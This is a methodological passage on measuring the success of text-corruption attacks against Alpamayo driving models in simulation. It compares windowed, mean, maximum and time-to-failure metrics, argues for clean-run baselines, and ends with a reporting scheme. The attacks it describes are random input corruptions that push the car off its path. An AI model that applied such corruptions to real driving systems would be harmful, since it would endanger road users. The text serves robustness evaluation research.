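Lambertenghi and colleagues left out the last 5 m before each failure in their street tests, so that the average would describe the driving before the car lost control. In the worked example, leaving out the last ten steps before the crash would lower the mean further, to 0.13 m. This makes sense for studying how a failure develops, but the average can't measure how bad the failure was. A summary of only successful runs has a similar problem. Under uniform noise in the laser scans, the car's average distance from its usual path was 2.77 m in the successful run and 4.85 m in the failed one.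 The researchers also report the share of the route completed and the type of failure, which supply some of the missing information.

AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recorded drives, also stops scoring early by default, at the first collision or road departure or once the car is 4 m from the recorded path. Cho and colleagues used these defaults and ran each model once in each of 913 scenes, without any attack. Alpamayo-R1 had at-fault collisions in 15.6% of scenes and the newer Alpamayo 2 Super in 8.4%, but their average maximum distances from the path were almost the same, at 2.78 m and 2.80 m.

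Some scores keep failed runs in the average and penalise them, but the penalties differ widely. For example, suppose a flawless drive ends in an at-fault collision with another vehicle after 90% of the route. *HUGSIM* (2024), a driving simulator, averages a safety score over all steps and multiplies it by the share of the route completed, so this drive could still get about 0.89 out of 1. *WZPlanner* (2026), which tests driving through roadworks, uses the driving score. With Bench2Drive's penalty for hitting a vehicle, the same drive would get 54 out of 100. In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), any road departure or at-fault collision reduces the score to zero. How heavily to penalise a crash is a value judgement, so researchers should also report collisions separately.

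Papers should also report which runs are missing. *WZPlanner* excludes no route because of poor driving, but only 211 of its 228 scheduled routes had valid results for all four methods it compares. Such gaps are harmless if they arise at random, but if a simulator tends to break down during violent crashes, the worst runs will be missing from the results.

### Counting sustained deviations

Teymoorianfard and colleagues tried to avoid the averaging problem by looking for a sustained deviation. They tested two NVIDIA models, Alpamayo1 (the Alpamayo-R1 above) and Alpamayo1.5, which was trained further with reinforcement learning. Both models drove 50 simulated clips in AlpaSim. The researchers corrupted the text anew at every step with random changes such as spelling errors, and did not search for especially harmful ones.

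Let p′(t) be the position of the car under attack, p⁰(t) its position in the unperturbed rollout and g(t) the position of the human-driven car in the recording. The excess deviation is

Δ(t) = ‖p′(t) − g(t)‖ − ‖p⁰(t) − g(t)‖.

The excess deviation is the attacked car's distance from the recorded position minus the unperturbed car's distance from it, so it doesn't measure how far apart the two simulated cars are. If the unperturbed car is 1 m to the left of the recorded position and the attacked car is 1 m to the right, the excess deviation is zero although the cars are 2 m apart. It is negative when the attacked car is closer to the recorded position than the unperturbed car is.

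The comparison uses positions at the same moment, so it counts differences in speed as well as direction. At 30 km/h, a car that is 0.06 seconds late is 0.5 m behind. An attack can therefore pass a 0.5 m threshold by making the car brake slightly earlier, even if the car stays exactly on its path.

In the main text, an attack succeeds if the mean excess deviation over some window of at least w consecutive steps exceeds a threshold. The appendix has a stricter rule that requires the excess deviation to exceed the threshold at every step in the window. By default, w is four and the threshold is 0.5 m. The appendix's results at these settings match the main results of 72% and 48%, so the main results probably use the stricter rule. The table shows how the results change with the settings.

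| Steps in a row above the threshold | Threshold | Success, Alpamayo1 | Success, Alpamayo1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 76% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| 11 | 0.5 m | 68% | 40% |
| 4 | 1 m | 58% | 34% |
| 4 | 2 m | 44% | 26% |
| 4 | 3 m | 32% | 20% |

For Alpamayo1, requiring eleven steps above the threshold instead of one lowers the attack's success rate by only 8 percentage points, while raising the threshold from 0.5 m to 3 m lowers it by 40. Teymoorianfard and colleagues conclude that most successes are not isolated spikes. The figures support this, but they don't rule out chance, because if a simulated car happens to brake a moment later than in the previous run, the gap between the two runs also lasts for many steps.

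With 50 clips, the results are also imprecise. If each clip counts once, the 95% confidence intervals are about 58% to 83% for Alpamayo1 and 35% to 61% for Alpamayo1.5.

### Does the rollout average understate success?

Teymoorianfard and colleagues argue that a rollout average can understate success when early deviations accumulate. At equal thresholds, a windowed mean never counts fewer successes than the rollout mean, because if the mean over all T steps exceeds the threshold and T is at least w, the whole rollout is itself a window that meets the condition.

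An attack can succeed on the windowed mean but fail on the rollout mean. In the worked example, the rollout mean is 0.27 m, but the mean over the last 20 steps is 0.86 m. Switching from the rollout mean to the windowed mean can only add successes, whatever caused the deviations, so a higher success rate would not by itself show that early errors matter.

The search for a window of at least w steps only needs to check lengths from w to 2w − 1. Any longer window can be split into two parts of at least w steps each, one of which has a mean at least as high as that of the whole window.

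The guarantee does not hold for the appendix's rule. Suppose a car weaves so that its excess deviation alternates between 1.2 m for ten steps and zero for ten steps. The mean is 0.6 m, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5 m, but the deviation never stays above the threshold for eleven steps in a row.

The researchers do not report results for both methods side by side, so we don't know how much the average would have understated success in these rollouts. But a mean can exceed 0.5 m only if at least one step does, so based on their single-step figures, the rollout mean would have counted at most 76% of clips as successes for Alpamayo1 and 50% for Alpamayo1.5 at that threshold. It could have counted anywhere from no clips to almost as many as the sustained rule did.

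Nor can these tests show that early errors caused the later deviation, since the corruption never stopped.

Much of the apparent effect of feedback in this study could come from how the attacks are scored. These closed-loop rates are much higher than the open-loop ones, even though they involved no search. In the open-loop test, the researchers tried up to 100 corruptions on each of 195 recorded scenes, and succeeded in 34% of scenes for Alpamayo1 and 12% for Alpamayo1.5. But an open-loop attack counted as a success if it raised the average displacement error by 1 m, which corresponds to a final error of about 3 m if the error grows with the square of time. At a 3 m threshold, the closed-loop rates are 32% and 20%, so the gap disappears for Alpamayo1 and shrinks for Alpamayo1.5. This conversion is rough, and the two tests differ in other ways.

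### Sustained deviations and accidents

Alpamayo1's success rate of 72% corresponds to 36 clips, but successful attacks added only about three or four collisions.

Accidents can also happen without a large excess deviation. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that it averaged 3 cm shortly before six road departures by Alpamayo1, and none of the six met the success condition. Before two wrong-lane events with Alpamayo1.5, it averaged −2.12 m, so the attacked car was, on average, closer to the recorded position than the unperturbed car was. These are very few cases, but they show that measuring excess deviation can't replace counting accidents.

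Accident counts also need a baseline. Alpamayo1.5 often left the road even without an attack, and some attacks reduced the number of road departures. In the larger test by Cho and colleagues, the two models left the road in 19% and 16% of scenes without an attack. If a run fails without the attack but not with it, the attack may have changed the run without making the driving safer.

### Chance differences between runs

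The table applies four success conditions to four invented rollouts of 100 steps. The threshold is always 0.5 m.

| Excess deviation | Mean | Any step | Four steps in a row | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows to 1.32 m, as in the worked example | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error of 0.8 m in a single recorded position | No | Yes | No | No |
| Swerve of 1.5 m for ten steps, then recovery | No | Yes | Yes | No |
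| Car stays on its path but 0.6 m behind throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The mean counts only the car that is slightly late, while the maximum counts all four, including the recording error. Requiring a difference to last four steps in a row removes that error but would keep any chance difference that lasts longer.

Scoring an attack by the worst moment in a rollout becomes less reliable as rollouts get longer. Suppose that in each ten-second stretch, two unperturbed runs have an independent 5% chance of differing enough to meet the success condition. The chance of a false success is then 5% in a ten-second run, 26% in a one-minute run and 79% in a five-minute run. The rollout mean usually becomes steadier with length, because chance differences partly cancel.

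A higher threshold makes a maximum less sensitive to chance. In one of its tests, *CCIL* (2023), a study of imitation learning for city driving, counts a 25-second run as off-road if the car's maximum sideways distance from the human driver's path over 250 steps is more than 2 m. Small chance differences won't reach 2 m, but the threshold also misses smaller deviations that matter in a narrow lane.

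Teymoorianfard and colleagues applied their stricter rule to changes in the meaning of the explanations that the models produce while driving. For Alpamayo1, 98% of rollouts had at least one step with a large change in each part of the explanation, but only 48% to 58% had eleven such steps in a row. Large increases in the explanation's length were even less persistent, occurring at some step in 44% of rollouts but for four steps in a row in only 8%. Without a comparison between clean runs, one can't tell how many of the brief changes came from the corruption.

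### Clean runs as a baseline

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that physics calculations, image processing and communication delays can give identical simulator tests different outcomes. Software engineers call such tests *flaky*. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes several studies in which the same scenario sometimes passes and sometimes fails in the same simulator.

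Estimates of how common this flakiness is vary widely. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of scenarios run in the simulator CARLA were potentially flaky. These rates may not hold for other simulators or success conditions.

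Subtracting a clean run from each attacked run removes the error that both runs share, but adds the clean run's own random variation. If the two runs vary equally and independently, the standard deviation of their difference is about 1.4 times that of either run alone. Subtracting the average of ten clean runs instead reduces this factor to about 1.05.

A better check is to score a second clean run as if it were an attack. If 20% of clean runs meet the success condition, an attack success rate of 72% is an increase of 52 percentage points. Teymoorianfard and colleagues don't report the clean-run rate for their closed-loop tests. Their 0.5 m threshold is small compared with the deviations in Cho and colleagues' clean runs, where the two Alpamayo models' maximum distance from the recorded path averaged about 2.8 m. If part of that distance varies from run to run, two clean runs could easily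 differ by 0.5 m by chance.

This check fails if the simulator is fully deterministic, because two clean runs are then identical. The false success rate is zero even if moving the car by a millimetre at the start would lead to a very different run. Researchers then need clean runs with different random seeds or slightly different starting positions. They can also make a harmless change to the same input that the attack alters. Teymoorianfard and colleagues did something similar in an open-loop test by replacing the usual text with correctly written text with different content. The average error of Alpamayo1's predicted paths fell from 0.93 m to between 0.84 m and 0.88 m. This suggests that the corruption matters more than a change of wording, but the same comparison in closed loop would be more informative.

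### Final error, time to failure and event rates

The final deviation captures late growth, but it misses a dangerous swerve if the car recovers. It also depends on when the run ends. For a driving attack, the time to the first failure is often more useful, as long as the calculation includes runs without a failure.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that wrong-lane and road-departure events came 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier on average under attack. But an average over only the runs that fail can be misleading. Suppose 5 of 50 clean runs fail, all at 6 seconds. Under attack, the same five fail at 5 seconds and ten others fail at 9 seconds. The attack makes all 15 runs worse, but the average time to failure rises from 6 to 7.7 seconds.

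Counting each run without a failure at its full length avoids this. If each run lasts 20 seconds, the average time driven before a failure falls from 18.6 to 16.3 seconds. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of driving in unfamiliar conditions, uses a similar measure. It limits each run to 200 steps, just under seven seconds, and records the share completed before the run ends. It also uses the same routes and random seeds for every model it compares.

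Event rates show what kind of failure occurred. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) divides infractions into two groups. The first is collisions with fixed objects and lane departures, which usually come from steering errors. The second is collisions with road users and failures to stop at red lights or stop signs, which usually involve speed or other traffic. A growing sideways deviation should mainly increase the first group. The rates are infractions per route, so one very bad route can raise them a lot. The share of routes with at least one infraction avoids this problem.

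A car that stops moving would score as safe on these measures, so blocked runs need to be counted separately, as in the tests by Zeng and colleagues.

### A reporting scheme

The following scheme would let readers see whether an attack worked and whether its effect grew.

1. Before running the attack, choose the success conditions, thresholds and maximum run length. Give the length of any window in seconds as well as steps.
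2. Run every scene at least five times clean and five times under attack. With 50 scenes, this takes 500 rollouts. Vary the random seeds or starting positions in the same way for both groups.
3. Subtract the average of the other clean runs in the same scene from each clean run, and apply the success condition to the result. Subtract the average of an equal number of clean runs from each attacked run. Report both success rates and the difference between them.
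4. Give results for several thresholds, including one with a physical meaning, such as the distance at which the car's wheels reach the lane line. Measure sideways deviation separately from being early or late.
5. Report collisions, road departures and blocked runs separately. Plot the share of runs without a failure against time, and keep runs that end early in every total.
6. Plot the excess deviation against time for the median run and the worst tenth, together with the number of runs still going. Give the rollout mean, the final value and the largest sustained value next to the plot.
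7. Repeat the attack but stop it partway, and plot what happens to the deviation afterwards. If it keeps growing for long after the input is clean again, the loop is probably amplifying it. A brief rise can also come from a heading error that the controller has not yet corrected.
8. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole scenes, because runs of the same scene tend to be similar.

*ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to driving software, resamples scenes this way. After one kind of retraining, a planner's closed-loop score fell by 0.27 from 0.53. The 95% interval for the fall was 0.15 to 0.40, which is wide even with 56 scenes and a large effect. When the training was repeated with a different random seed, the score fell by 0.24.

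The main result of an attack study could read like this, with invented numbers: "Over 20 seconds, the car left its lane in 46% of attacked runs and 12% of clean runs, a difference of 34 percentage points (95% interval 22 to 46). When the attack stopped after 5 seconds, the difference was 9 points (−1 to 19)." A reader could conclude that the attack works, but that most of its effect depends on continuing it past 5 seconds.
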